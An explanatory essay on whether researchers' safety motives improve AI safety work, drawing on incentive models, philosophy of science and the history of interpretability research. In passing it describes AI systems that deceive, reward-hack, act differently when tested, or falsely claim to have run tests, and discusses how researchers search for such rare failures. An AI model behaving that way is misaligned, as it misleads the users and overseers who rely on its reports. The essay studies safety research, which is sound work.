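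SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the non-profit Palisade Research has recorded interviews with 22 current and former employees of AI companies and published 12 of them. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and said he would leave if he didn't believe that his work directly reduced the risk. His work on modular addition began with a holiday puzzle, but a person's reason for starting a line of work needn't be their reason for staying in it. His colleague Mary Phuong encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and it admits that members of safety teams are over-represented and that most of those who agreed had something to say. The interviews therefore show that people with a strong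 safety motive work at these companies, but not how many.

### Selecting for motive

Some AI safety researchers were recruited into the field. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, describes how a community that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, recruits and sustains its members. The paper examines the community's web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. In its typical story, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of machines cleverer than people, and decides on a career reducing risks from AI. The student then joins a technology company and keeps up with safety research on the community's forums. Students who find the argument silly stop attending the group, so nobody has to demand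 the right beliefs.

Training programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers, add another filter. Their applicants are likely to care about the subject already, though this becomes less true as the programmes become a route to well-paid jobs. Grantmakers can select for motive more directly. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, gave grants in 2022 that strengthened the effective altruist community and its influence on how outsiders think about AI.

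Employers can do the same when they hire. Anthropic reportedly prefers to staff its safety teams with people who share its mission. Coxon's impression of the staff there is consistent with that preference, but also with people picking up the concern from their colleagues. Applicants choose employers as well. One person quoted in *Irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees* says that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who care a lot often leave because of the stress.

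Selecting for motive shrinks the pool of talent. Suppose 1,000 people could do a job and 200 of them have a safety motive. If motive is unrelated to ability, a company that hires the best ten of the 200 will get only about two of the ten best overall, and its tenth hire will rank around fiftieth. The loss is smaller if people who care about safety also know more about it, which is plausible because they have had a reason to read about it for years. The loss is larger if the test for motive mostly selects applicants who know what to say, which is the gatekeeping problem that worried Ngo.

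A narrow test may also exclude people who have a different safety motive. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh fear that equating safety with existential risk shuts out researchers who are committed to safety but approach it differently, and that it could create resistance to safety measures among people who doubt the predictions of extinction. A community that trains and funds its own members may also hear less from everyone else. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who worry about extinction escaped academia's drawbacks by building their own intellectual world outside the universities, but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

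In return, employers and funders hope for researchers who will stay with a dangerous problem when nobody is checking, and who won't move to whatever pays better. In the example above, these habits would have to matter more than the difference between the tenth-best person and the fiftieth. That could well be true when researchers choose their own problems and have little supervision, but it is less plausible when a manager sets a clear task and can tell whether the work is good.

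### Why a correlation wouldn't prove much

Given how the field recruits, we would expect people with a safety motive to produce most of the best safety research even if motive made no difference to quality. If universities, companies and funders give mentors, money and access to models largely to people who profess the motive, those people will produce most of the results.

People also choose their topics, so the typical researcher on deceptive AI will probably be afraid of it, whether or not the fear improves the research. A job can produce the motive too, as it did for Hilton's colleagues who came to care about existential risk after joining OpenAI. Someone who surveyed them later might wrongly conclude that they had joined because of that concern.

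Funders make researchers' motives harder to study when they reward stated motives. If every successful grant proposal mentions catastrophic risk, a researcher can't use the proposals to compare people who worry about it with people who don't.

Better evidence would come from events that change researchers' funding but not their convictions, such as the collapse of FTX in November 2022. The Future Fund dissolved, and its grantees lost a source of support for reasons unrelated to their beliefs or the quality of their work. A study could follow what they did next and compare those who had given different reasons for their research. That would help show whether a safety motive keeps people working on a problem after the grant runs out.

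## Why might a researcher's motive change the result?

Until someone does a study like that, the argument rests mostly on how motive could affect research. A proof or a line of code works the same way whoever wrote it, so people who think motive matters have to look at the choices a researcher makes before there is any result to check.

### Choices that nobody checks

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an AI coding assistant ever claims to have run tests that it didn't run. She has already chosen this problem over a more fashionable one. Next she chooses what to try, including how many conversations to check. If the assistant makes a false claim in one conversation out of 1,000, she has a 74% chance of finding none in 300 conversations and a 5% chance of finding none in 3,000.

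A referee can see how many conversations a researcher examined and ask for more, but it is much harder to tell whether she examined the right ones. For example, an AI assistant might make false claims only when the tests take an hour to run and the user sounds impatient. A referee would not find the problem by checking 3,000 quick, easy jobs. Someone who has worked with the assistant for weeks might suspect it, but a referee probably wouldn't.

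A researcher also decides when to stop looking. Stopping at the first reassuring result is tempting because she can write it up at once, and another month of searching might turn up contrary evidence. She then decides what to publish. If she builds a detector for false claims that works on three assistants and fails on a fourth, she can report all four results or describe the first three and leave the fourth for "future work".

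A researcher who fears the harm has a reason to take the harder option each time. Her salary and reputation give her little reason to do so, because nobody would notice if she took the easier one. This argument doesn't assume that worried researchers are cleverer or more honest than others. It is most convincing where mistakes stay hidden for a long time. If thousands of customers will run into a fault next week, the company will hear about it whatever the researcher's motive. But customers may never notice the rare, concealed failures that worry Ngo most.

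Motives other than safety also work when nobody is watching. A careful experimenter may report the fourth assistant simply out of professional habit, and a curious one may pursue an odd result for longer than a frightened one would. But professional habit helps less with choosing a problem, since it mostly concerns how to do a study properly once it has begun. Curiosity ends when the puzzle stops being interesting, which may be well before the danger has gone.

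### Paying outsiders

Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that a funder can't get people to make these choices well by hiring the best scientists in the world and ignoring what they care about. He says funders can't expect great alignment work from paying $5 million each to "legible geniuses" from other fields, meaning people whose achievements outsiders can easily recognise. These people are used to learning quickly whether a result is good, and they may do worse without that feedback. They also chose fields where their talent would show, even if humanity needed it elsewhere. They probably don't know where the real difficulties are or how to tell good alignment work from bad, and he thinks the funders can't tell either.

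Only the point about choosing a field where talent shows is about motive. The others are about skill and whether anyone can judge the work. By skill, Yudkowsky means noticing deadly problems without anyone pointing them out, which he says he doesn't know how to train in others. A wish to prevent harm might make someone look for such problems, but it doesn't guarantee they will find them.

It is also hard to tell who can see alignment problems without prompting. In a comment under Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a reader praises *Risks From Learned Optimization*, an earlier work on alignment, but remembers it as "prompted" rather than written from scratch. Many people now entering the field have read Yudkowsky or someone he influenced, so it would be hard for them to show that they would have seen the problems on their own.

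Yudkowsky is just as harsh about people already in the field, writing that almost all of them work on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper. He expects another billion dollars to produce mostly noise, because the field can't recognise real progress. Many of these people profess a safety motive, but on his account they still do what gets them published and funded. If he is right, funders gain much less than they might hope by selecting for motive.

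He concedes that very talented people have better odds if they are genuinely interested and have done the reading, especially in their twenties. He would also have a little more hope if funders separated advance payments to people who might produce good work from a credible promise of large rewards for anyone who has produced it. But the promised rewards still depend on someone who can recognise good work.

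*AGI Ruin* reports no trial of paying eminent outsiders to work on alignment, but others have proposed trying it. *Recruit the World's Best for AGI Alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests offering Fields medallists and Nobel laureates salaries comparable to those of top athletes and actors, at least as an experiment. *Convincing All Capability Researchers* suggests paying capabilities researchers a million dollars each for three months' work on alignment, with another $100 million for a solution that alignment researchers can't refute. *Convincing All Capability Researchers* concedes that they probably wouldn't make any progress, but predicts that they would become much more willing to say that alignment is a real unsolved problem. The payments would mainly be a way to make researchers more concerned about alignment, in the hope that this would lead to better research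 or more cautious colleagues.

Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, explains more fully why funders can't judge the work. He is writing about handing alignment research to AI systems, but he bases his argument on examples of human clients and experts. He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't draw them and can't get the client to understand why.

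Wentworth thinks real clients often do worse, because it takes some expertise to recognise an expert. A clueless client is at least as likely to hire somebody equally clueless, or somebody happy to hide the problems, as to hire a real expert. The client then can't tell that the work has failed, so they can't use the usual remedy of seeing what went wrong and trying again.

A client in this position depends on the expert to volunteer bad news, so it helps if the expert cares about the outcome. But Wentworth recommends that the client learn more about the subject. He thinks even partial knowledge helps, because a manager who has thought about many ways for alignment to fail is more likely to spot one. This gives funders and managers a reason to study the subject, but it supports hiring worried people only indirectly, since a sincere expert who misunderstands the problem can mislead the client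 as badly as a cynical one.

A reviewer of Wentworth's post thinks it neglects the main reason for hope, which is that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. The reviewer says that if this were mostly false, even someone who had fully solved alignment couldn't convince most of the relevant people. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike also claims that checking academic research, including alignment research, is easier than producing it. His audience discussed digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce.

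A signature is unusually easy to check, whereas checking a claim that a system has no rare failures requires repeating the search for them. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sensibly argues that some kinds of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. A researcher's motive should then matter least where the work is easy to check. Nanda's explanation of how a network does modular addition is a good example, because anyone can delete the five frequencies the network is said to use and see whether it stops working.

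### Researchers who want credit

Philosophers of science have argued that a field of people who mainly want to be famous can do better than a field of people who only want the truth, though someone who mainly wants fame may seem a poor choice for work that nobody checks.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give an individual chemist the better chance. But if every chemist therefore uses X-rays and only models would have worked, the whole community fails.

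Kitcher gives a formula for this. With n people on a method, its chance of success is a(1 − e^(−kn)), where a is its chance with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly extra people help. He assumes that at most one method will succeed, so the two chances can simply be added. The best number of people to put on X-rays, out of N, is then

n = N/2 + ln(a₁/a₂)/(2k)

where a₁ is the value for X-rays and a₂ the value for models. For example, take 20 chemists with a₁ = 0.5, a₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.2.

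| What the chemists do | On X-rays | On models | Chance that the community succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each picks the more promising method | 20 | 0 | 49.1% |
| Each tries to win a prize | 14 | 6 | 67.9% |
| They divide in the best possible way | 11 | 9 | 69.5% |

The prize goes to one of the chemists using the winning method, each of whom has an equal chance of getting it. When all 20 use X-rays, each has about a 2.5% chance. The first to switch to models would have a 5.4% chance, so somebody switches, and others follow until nobody gains by switching. The chemists end up close to the best division between the methods, even though none of them was trying to help the community.

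Michael Strevens applies similar reasoning to the custom of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), he explains the custom as a way to allocate researchers among competing programmes, and argues that it works especially well where a second success adds little to the first. *Novelty vs. Replicability* (Romero 2017) explains that when only the winners get credit, more researchers join the programmes most likely to win than if every programme earned credit in proportion to its expected value, though some still prefer a less crowded programme.

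*Research Motivations and "The Division of Cognitive Labor"* objects to Kitcher's account of truth-seekers, arguing that someone who loves the truth might choose a neglected approach because there is more left to discover. Kitcher also considers people who want the community to find the answer, whoever gets there first. He treats this as an altruistic ideal, quite different from what philosophers usually mean by rationality.

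A safety motive looks a lot like that ideal. Someone who wants to prevent a disaster shouldn't mind who prevents it, and should go wherever an extra person helps most. If all 20 chemists thought this way and knew what the others were doing, they would settle at 11 and 9. Kitcher's argument therefore suggests that a safety motive may improve little on credit here, since it raises the chance of success only from 67.9% to 69.5%, but it doesn't show that credit works better. Real people with a safety motive may also crowd into whichever approach their community admires.

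Credit gives researchers less reason to switch to a method that needs several people to produce results. A chemist who switches alone gains almost nothing, so a large community can stay stuck on one method. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. A funder could do the same for a neglected safety problem by paying for a team. A researcher who cares enough to work without credit might also start on the problem, but unless others join her, she will make no more progress than the lone chemist.

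All this depends on credit going to work that has real value. Kitcher assumes that any answer to the chemists' question is "recognizably either correct or incorrect". Romero argues that much of science doesn't meet this condition, because referees check a paper's methods but don't repeat its experiments, so the scientists who get the credit may not have made the contribution. He cites a large project that replicated only about 39% of the published psychology findings it tested. The biotechnology company Amgen tried to replicate 53 landmark papers in cancer research and succeeded with 11%. Other researchers had cited the papers that failed to replicate about as often as the ones that replicated.

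In AI safety, a team that produces the first unbroken defence gets much more credit than a team that spends six months trying and failing to break it. Strevens's argument for rewarding whoever gets a result first assumes that the second result adds little, but here it may be worth more than the first.

However, Romero's figures don't show that people with nobler motives would have done better. Researchers who want to help can still believe their own experiments too soon. Plenty of cancer researchers presumably want to cure cancer, and that didn't prevent the failures Amgen found.

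### Visible and hidden work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. They start from the debate over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach the basic skills on the tests. Similarly, a factory worker paid by the piece may make more pieces of lower quality or neglect the machines. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that pay affects how workers divide their attention among tasks, as well as how hard they work. When an employer can't measure an important part of the job, it can be best to pay a fixed wage, even if the rest is easy to measure.

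Their model includes chance, workers' dislike of risk and the employer's choice of contract. The version below is a simplification that leaves all of this out and adds a term for the researcher's own concern. A researcher divides her effort between visible output v, such as papers and demonstrations, and hidden reliability h, such as searching for failures after the first reassuring test. She chooses the v and h that maximise

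p·v + (θ + m)·h − ½(v² + h²) − c·v·h

Here p is the reward for output, θ is her own concern about reliability, and m is any reward for measured reliability. The squared terms make each kind of work more tiring the more of it she does. When c is above zero, the last term makes each kind of work harder the more she does of the other.

At the best mix, a little more of either kind of work would cost her exactly as much as it gains, so

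v = p − c·h and h = θ + m − c·v

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

h = (θ + m − c·p)/(1 − c²)

This holds when v and h are both positive. If the formula gives a negative h, she does no hidden work and v = p. The table uses c = 0.5.

| Case | p | θ | m | Output v | Reliability h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low concern | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| High concern | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
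| Low concern, reliability measured | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| High concern, larger reward for output | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Low concern, fixed wage | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The researcher with low concern cares about reliability, but not enough to change her work. She would do hidden work only if her concern exceeded c·p, which is 0.5 here. She therefore has no safety motive, if that means a wish strong enough to affect what she does. Whether a person has such a motive depends partly on her pay. If her employer raises the reward for output from 1 to 1.6, even the researcher with high concern stops doing hidden work, although she cares as much as before. An observer might wrongly conclude that she had lost her convictions.

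High concern also reduces visible output from 1 to 0.8, so a manager who counts papers will rate the more careful researcher lower. Over several rounds of promotion, this could leave a company with fewer careful people in charge, even if nobody intended it.

If the employer adds a reward of 0.6 for reliability, the researcher with low concern does exactly the same work as the one with high concern. Measurement can therefore replace motive in this model, but only if the measure is quite good. Suppose only two-thirds of the 0.6 rewards real reliability, and the rest rewards something that looks like it, such as a long safety appendix. The low-concern researcher's total incentive for reliability is then 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, and her reward for output is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. Since 0.6 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 0, she does no hidden work, and the employer gets only more output and longer appendices.

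Bad measures have even led to fraud. In his Nobel lecture, Holmstrom (2018) gives the example of the bank Wells Fargo, where some managers sold phony accounts to increase their bonuses.

A fixed wage also helps the researcher with low concern, because no reward for visible output competes with her small preference for reliability. In this version she produces no visible output at all, which is unrealistic because people also publish out of curiosity or pride. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, with strong incentives only for the first. An AI company could reward one team for new features and pay a separate team a flat salary to look for faults. The second team would still need some reason to look hard, whether concern, professional pride or an outside check such as an audit.

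Researchers need less checking when they share their employer's objective. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer needs no incentive pay if the worker shares its objective. An AI company whose objective is mostly revenue doesn't get this benefit from hiring researchers who worry about safety, because their objective differs from its own. It may even prefer researchers who care less about safety.

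The numbers are arbitrary, and nobody has measured θ in real researchers, but the model helps show which facts matter. Motive adds little if reliability is easy to measure or hardly competes with output for a researcher's time. If reliability is hard to measure and competes strongly with output, motive can determine whether a researcher does any hidden work.

### When caring makes judgement worse

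In the model, the researcher cares about reliability itself, but a real researcher cares about what she believes reliability to be. If her theory of the danger is wrong, a stronger motive makes her put more work into the wrong precautions, for the same reason that a badly designed bonus would.

People find it hard to give up a theory they have built their careers on, and harder still if they believe humanity needs it to avoid disaster. A commenter on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* suspects something like this of a group of alignment researchers, who kept to their approach as deep learning improved greatly instead of adapting to the kind of systems companies were building. Their persistence doesn't prove attachment, since they may have had good reasons to think the newer approach was hopeless.

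Stubbornness can also help the field while harming a researcher's own judgement. Kitcher's example is Alexander du Toit, a geologist who kept defending continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physical calculations seemed to rule it out. Du Toit may have been unreasonable given the evidence he had, but geology benefited because a few people did not abandon the idea. Stubbornness doesn't help in this way when nearly everyone in a small field is stubborn about the same theory, or when the stubborn person decides whether a particular system is safe to release.

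Fear of a catastrophe also gives people a reason to overstate. Suppose a researcher thinks that missing a real danger would be 100 times as bad as raising a false alarm. She should then raise the alarm whenever she thinks the chance of danger is above about 1%. This may be a sensible rule for deciding when to investigate further. But if she announces that the system is dangerous, rather than that it has a 1% chance of being dangerous, most of her announcements near that threshold will be wrong, and people may stop listening after a few false alarms.

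In some cases, people who care about the truth may even be more tempted to cheat. *Research Motivations and "The Division of Cognitive Labor"* describes an argument by the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright that truth-seeking scientists may promote more fraud than scientists who seek credit. Someone who is certain that a model is deceptive, but whose experiment is not quite convincing, may feel that altering the data would help everyone reach the right conclusion. A colleague who mainly wants a good reputation has more to lose if anyone finds out, though wanting a good reputation can also lead people to cheat when they expect to get away with it.

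Members of a group with a shared cause may also trust one another too much. Suppose ten researchers review a safety plan, and each has a 30% chance of missing its main flaw. If they judge independently, all ten will miss it about six times in a million. If nine of them follow the most respected member, the group will miss it 30% of the time, but the plan will still appear to have ten independent approvals.

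Yudkowsky complains of this kind of deference in *AGI Ruin*, writing that some effective altruists are too "modest" to trust their own judgement when they see apparently gaping holes in what serious-looking people believe. But a commenter under *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* objects to someone who frequently praises his own expertise and calls other people's contributions fake, which the commenter thinks raises that person's status and lowers that of others. A newcomer who cares deeply about the cause may find it especially hard to contradict somebody who seems to understand the danger better than anyone else.

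People without a safety motive have these faults too. Researchers who want credit also cling to the theories that made them famous, and a product team has an incentive to believe that its product is safe. But different motives are likely to bias people in different directions. A worried researcher tends to overestimate both a system's danger and the value of her own remedy, while someone whose bonus depends on the launch tends to stop testing too early.

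This is a reason to mix motives within a team or a field. Ryan Muldoon's review *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor* finds that many of the benefits of dividing up research come from differences among the researchers. His finding is about science in general and doesn't imply that every mixture is good. If the launch team can overrule the worried researcher whenever they disagree, adding her to the team won't change when the team stops testing.

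## What does the history of interpretability show?

Researchers have looked inside neural networks for well over a decade, some because they fear an AI catastrophe, some because they want better products, and some because they are very curious about how the networks work. They have often applied the same methods to similar networks, so interpretability is a good place to check whether motive changes what researchers produce.

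### Chris Olah's career

In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University set out to learn why image-recognition networks worked so well and how to improve them. They gave no safety reasons for the work. They traced the activity of units deep in a network back to the parts of a photograph that had caused it. They found weaknesses in the leading network of the time from the resulting images, and it made fewer mistakes after they changed its early layers. Interpretability was therefore making AI more capable before most safety researchers took it up.

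Olah's early work looks similar from the outside. At Google Brain he helped create DeepDream, which exaggerates whatever a network detects in a picture, so that dogs can appear in clouds. He also worked on feature visualisation, which builds an image from scratch to activate one chosen part of a network as strongly as possible. By 2019 he led the Clarity team at OpenAI, according to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019).

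In March 2020, OpenAI researchers began the Circuits thread, a series of posts that explained individual neurons by the weights connecting them. As Saphra and Wiegreffe recount in *Mechanistic?* (2024), Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency maps. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that mattered most to a network's answer, and other researchers had begun to distrust them. Olah and others from the Circuits project then moved to Anthropic, where they studied language models instead of image models.

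Olah isn't a clean example of a researcher without a safety motive, because he was thinking hard about safety before he did most of the work that made him known. In 2016, the year after DeepDream, he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Dario Amodei and others. The paper lists practical ways AI systems can go wrong by accident, such as reward hacking. His employer, Anthropic, also has a safety reason for the work. Amodei, now its chief executive, has argued that training could make a model deceptive or power-seeking, and that people will have to see inside models much more clearly to find out whether it has.

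The people around Olah are a slightly better example. In a comment under Hubinger's post, Olah wrote that anything new in his views owed much to a group of researchers connected with Distill, an online machine learning journal. One idea he credited to them was "microscope AI", which means training a network and then studying what it has learned, rather than letting it act in the world. He added that not everyone in the group shared his views on safety. So people who disagreed with him about safety probably helped shape ideas that alignment researchers then took seriously.

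### What has the work been worth?

Researchers can take an idea seriously for years without it making anything safer. Daniel Filan, who reviewed evhub's post about a year later, used go as a test case for microscope AI. Strong go programs had been freely available for a couple of years, and players had learned a lot from their moves and their estimates of who was winning. But as far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about go by examining the programs' internals. He also doubted that Olah's team could keep inspecting neurons by hand as networks grew.

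People who know the field well disagree strongly about the value of Olah's work. Ngo wrote in a comment on his own 2024 post about defining alignment research that Olah "has done more than almost anyone else to benefit alignment". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks the work is almost irrelevant to alignment and that Olah's motivation largely explains why.

Another reader asked whether Habryka had inferred that the work was irrelevant from what he believed about Olah's motives. Habryka said he hadn't, and that on his detailed models of the alignment problem, Olah's work is interesting but about as relevant as the work of top capabilities researchers. It is reasonable to judge the work on technical grounds first and then ask whether motive explains the result, because a verdict inferred from Olah's motives couldn't be evidence that motive matters. However, Habryka didn't set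 out his models in that exchange, so readers can't check them.

Habryka did name people whose work he considers relevant, including Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom. Nearly everyone he named is known for worrying about AI catastrophe. That may be because worry leads people to the right problems, or because they share much of Habryka's picture of the danger and people tend to find work relevant when it addresses the danger they have in mind.

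To see what Olah's career says about motive, one needs to know both what drove him and what the work achieved.

| | The work made AI much safer | The work was nearly irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| **Mainly curiosity** | Counts against claim (a), that a useful result needs a safety motive | Fits the view that motive matters |
| **Mainly concern about harm** | Fits the view that motive matters | Shows that a safety motive isn't sufficient |

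Ngo can't say how to classify Olah's motivation, and he and Habryka disagree about whether Olah's work was good for alignment. Until that disagreement is settled, both can cite Olah as evidence. Ngo can say that a great deal of curiosity produced great alignment work, and Habryka can say that too much curiosity produced the wrong work.

Ngo and the commenter also drew opposite conclusions about hiring. Ngo would much rather an interpretability team hire someone who is fascinated by neural networks but hardly thinks about alignment than someone who cares deeply about AI going well but finds the networks dull. The commenter preferred the second candidate and cited Sam Marks, who tries to make interpretability techniques useful. The commenter thought this gave Marks more leverage than most researchers, but admitted that he builds on work by people who didn't start from a practical goal.

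### Two communities, similar methods

A comparison between groups would be more informative than one man's career, and Saphra and Wiegreffe describe something close to such a comparison. By 2016, academics who study language processing were publishing analyses of what neural networks learn about grammar. In 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which quickly became one of the most popular workshops at their conferences, and by 2020 the main conference had a track for the subject.

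The second community formed around the researchers who had moved to Anthropic. Its members came from outside language research or outside machine learning altogether. Many joined because they thought language models might pose an existential risk and that understanding the models could reduce it. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publishing at all because they feared the findings would help others build more capable systems.

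The newcomers kept rediscovering things the academics already knew. One example is probing, which means training a simple classifier on a network's internal activity to see whether the activity contains some piece of information, such as which words are nouns. Academics had used probes for years, and in 2023 one of these academics joked on Twitter that it was the time of year when people reinvent probing again. They had also learned to be careful with probes, because badly designed ones appeared to extract more from random numbers than from a trained network.

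Activation patching has a similar history. A researcher copies part of a network's internal activity from one run into another to see whether the output changes. In his guide to the field, Nanda credited the technique to a 2022 paper from David Bau's laboratory, although two academic groups had already used it on language models in 2020.

Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the academic tradition themselves and may be quick to notice when newcomers overlook it, but the publication dates support their account. They also credit the newcomers' contributions. Earlier researchers had described single attention heads, the parts of a transformer that retrieve information from earlier in a text, and the newcomers explained how pairs of heads work together. The newcomers also brought energy, students and money, including millions of dollars in grants from charities connected with effective altruism. By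 2024 many academics had started calling their own work "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest they did so partly because students need advisers and funders need people to fund.

So people without the newcomers' fears invented many of the methods first, as one would expect if claim (a) is false, at least for methods. The comparison counts more heavily against claim (b), that a field needs safety-motivated people to choose the right problems. If fear of catastrophe guided the newcomers' choices, their favourite topics should differ from the academics' and look more like a list of dangers. Saphra and Wiegreffe find that the academics like to borrow from linguistics and the theory of computation, while the newcomers like to study circuits and how networks change during training. Neither set of topics looks much like a list of dangers. The newcomers did connect their topics to safety, by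 arguing that anyone who fully understood a network could check it for anything. But that argument justifies almost any work on a network's insides, so they could still choose whatever they found interesting.

### Induction heads

The newcomers' best-known early discovery about language models is the induction head, a mechanism that lets a model continue a pattern it has already seen. Suppose a model reads "Marta Kowalski rang. Marta" and has to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It can do this with two attention heads in different layers. The simplified example below treats each word as one token.

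| Token | Marta | Kowalski | rang | Marta | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the first head adds** | (nothing before it) | "follows Marta" | "follows Kowalski" | "follows rang" | |

The first head marks every token with a record of the token before it. When the model reaches the second "Marta", the induction head searches the earlier text for a token with the record "follows Marta". It finds "Kowalski" and raises that word's score as the next token. Because the method requires no knowledge of Marta or surnames, it works just as well on nonsense. For example, the model can predict B after the sequence A B A B A.

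Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied these heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). In-context learning means getting better at prediction over the course of a text, without any change to the model's weights. They measured it by subtracting the model's average error on the 50th token of a text from its average error on the 500th. They said it matters for safety because if a model keeps learning as it reads, people will find it harder to anticipate what it will do after a very long text.

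Other researchers used the discovery to build faster models. A transformer compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary as they read, so the work grows only slightly faster than the text. They were good with audio and other signals but lagged behind transformers on language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) investigated the reasons for this gap.

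Fu and colleagues gave small models two tests, which Olsson's team had linked to most of a transformer's in-context learning. In the induction test, a special marker appears in the middle of a string of letters and again at the end, and the model has to recall which letter followed the marker the first time. In the associative recall test, the model sees pairs such as a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 and then the letter a, and has to answer 2. Existing state space models failed the first test badly and were unreliable on the second. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models lacked the ability to remember what came just after a particular event and to compare tokens from different places in the text.

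They then designed a layer, called H3, to supply both. It makes three versions of its input, Q, K and V, and computes

output = Q ⊙ D(S(K) ⊙ V)

where ⊙ means multiplying number by number. S is a short-term memory that holds the last few tokens, and D is a long-term memory. In the example, when the model reads 2, S still holds the a that came before it. Multiplying the two lets the 2 through into D, where it stays. When a appears again at the end, the multiplication by Q lets the 2 out. Between them, the two memories do much the same job as the two attention heads in the Marta example.

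Fu and colleagues tested two-layer models on the puzzles, then trained larger ones, with about 125 million weights, on ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Model | Induction test | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
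| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap. A hybrid of H3 with two ordinary attention layers did better than the transformer, scoring 19.6. However, when Fu and colleagues put two attention layers into the older Gated State Spaces model, it scored 19.8. A model with two attention layers can presumably form induction heads by itself, so H3's special design adds little. The insight from interpretability improved the score by about three points in a model without attention, but by only 0.2 in a hybrid.

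Several of the same people later designed Hyena, which doesn't use attention. Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) report in *Hyena Hierarchy* that it is twice as fast as highly optimised attention on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, and 100 times as fast on 64,000. The recall and induction tasks that guided the design come from mechanistic interpretability research. The team's blog post, also titled *Hyena Hierarchy* (Hazy Research, 2023), lists that research among the advances without which the work "would not have been possible".

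That acknowledgement is probably too generous. Associative recall is an older test, and researchers trying to replace attention would eventually have asked what attention does well. Neither H3 nor Hyena became the standard design for language models, and in later experiments on associative recall both failed where transformers succeeded. So the capability spillover was real, like the one from RLHF, but fairly small.

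Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads for safety reasons, but other people still used their results to build faster models. The Ermon Group's researchers gave a different reason for their work in *Hyena Hierarchy*, saying they started "because we just want to know!" In 2019, Olah expected interpretability to bring benefits well before it accelerated capabilities, and wrote that he would be a bit more cautious if it already seemed to be accelerating them. A safety motive can make people think about such effects in advance, but once they publish, they can't control who uses the result. The only sure precaution is secrecy, which some of the newcomers recommended, but it would also have kept the result from other safety researchers.

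### The DeepMind team changes course

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, a decision it explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now begins with a goal that would help AGI go well, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. It then picks a "proxy task", a measurable version of the problem on a current model, and tries the simplest methods first.

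One reason for the change is that newer models show behaviour that safety researchers used to only speculate about, including deception and reward hacking. The team also thinks AGI may be only two to five years away, and wants its work to be useful in time. Another reason is that full reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach, and the team was disappointed by how slow progress had been, both its own and everyone else's. Even some very small networks are still not understood. *AlgZoo*, a post from January 2026, concerns "uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters", while commercial models have billions.

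The team's main evidence is its own work on sparse autoencoders. A single neuron in a neural network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's activity as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, in the hope that each item will mean one thing. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It judged progress by how closely the rewritten activity matched the original for a given number of items, and the score improved. But nobody knew what score would be good enough, or what a better score would let anyone do.

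The team learned much more when it tried the autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on the dictionary items would handle unfamiliar data better than one built on the raw activity, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders also did poorly at making a model forget things, though they helped researchers find features nobody had thought to look for, such as a signal for whether the model recognises a person's name. People have little reason to exaggerate the failure of their own project, so this evidence is fairly credible.

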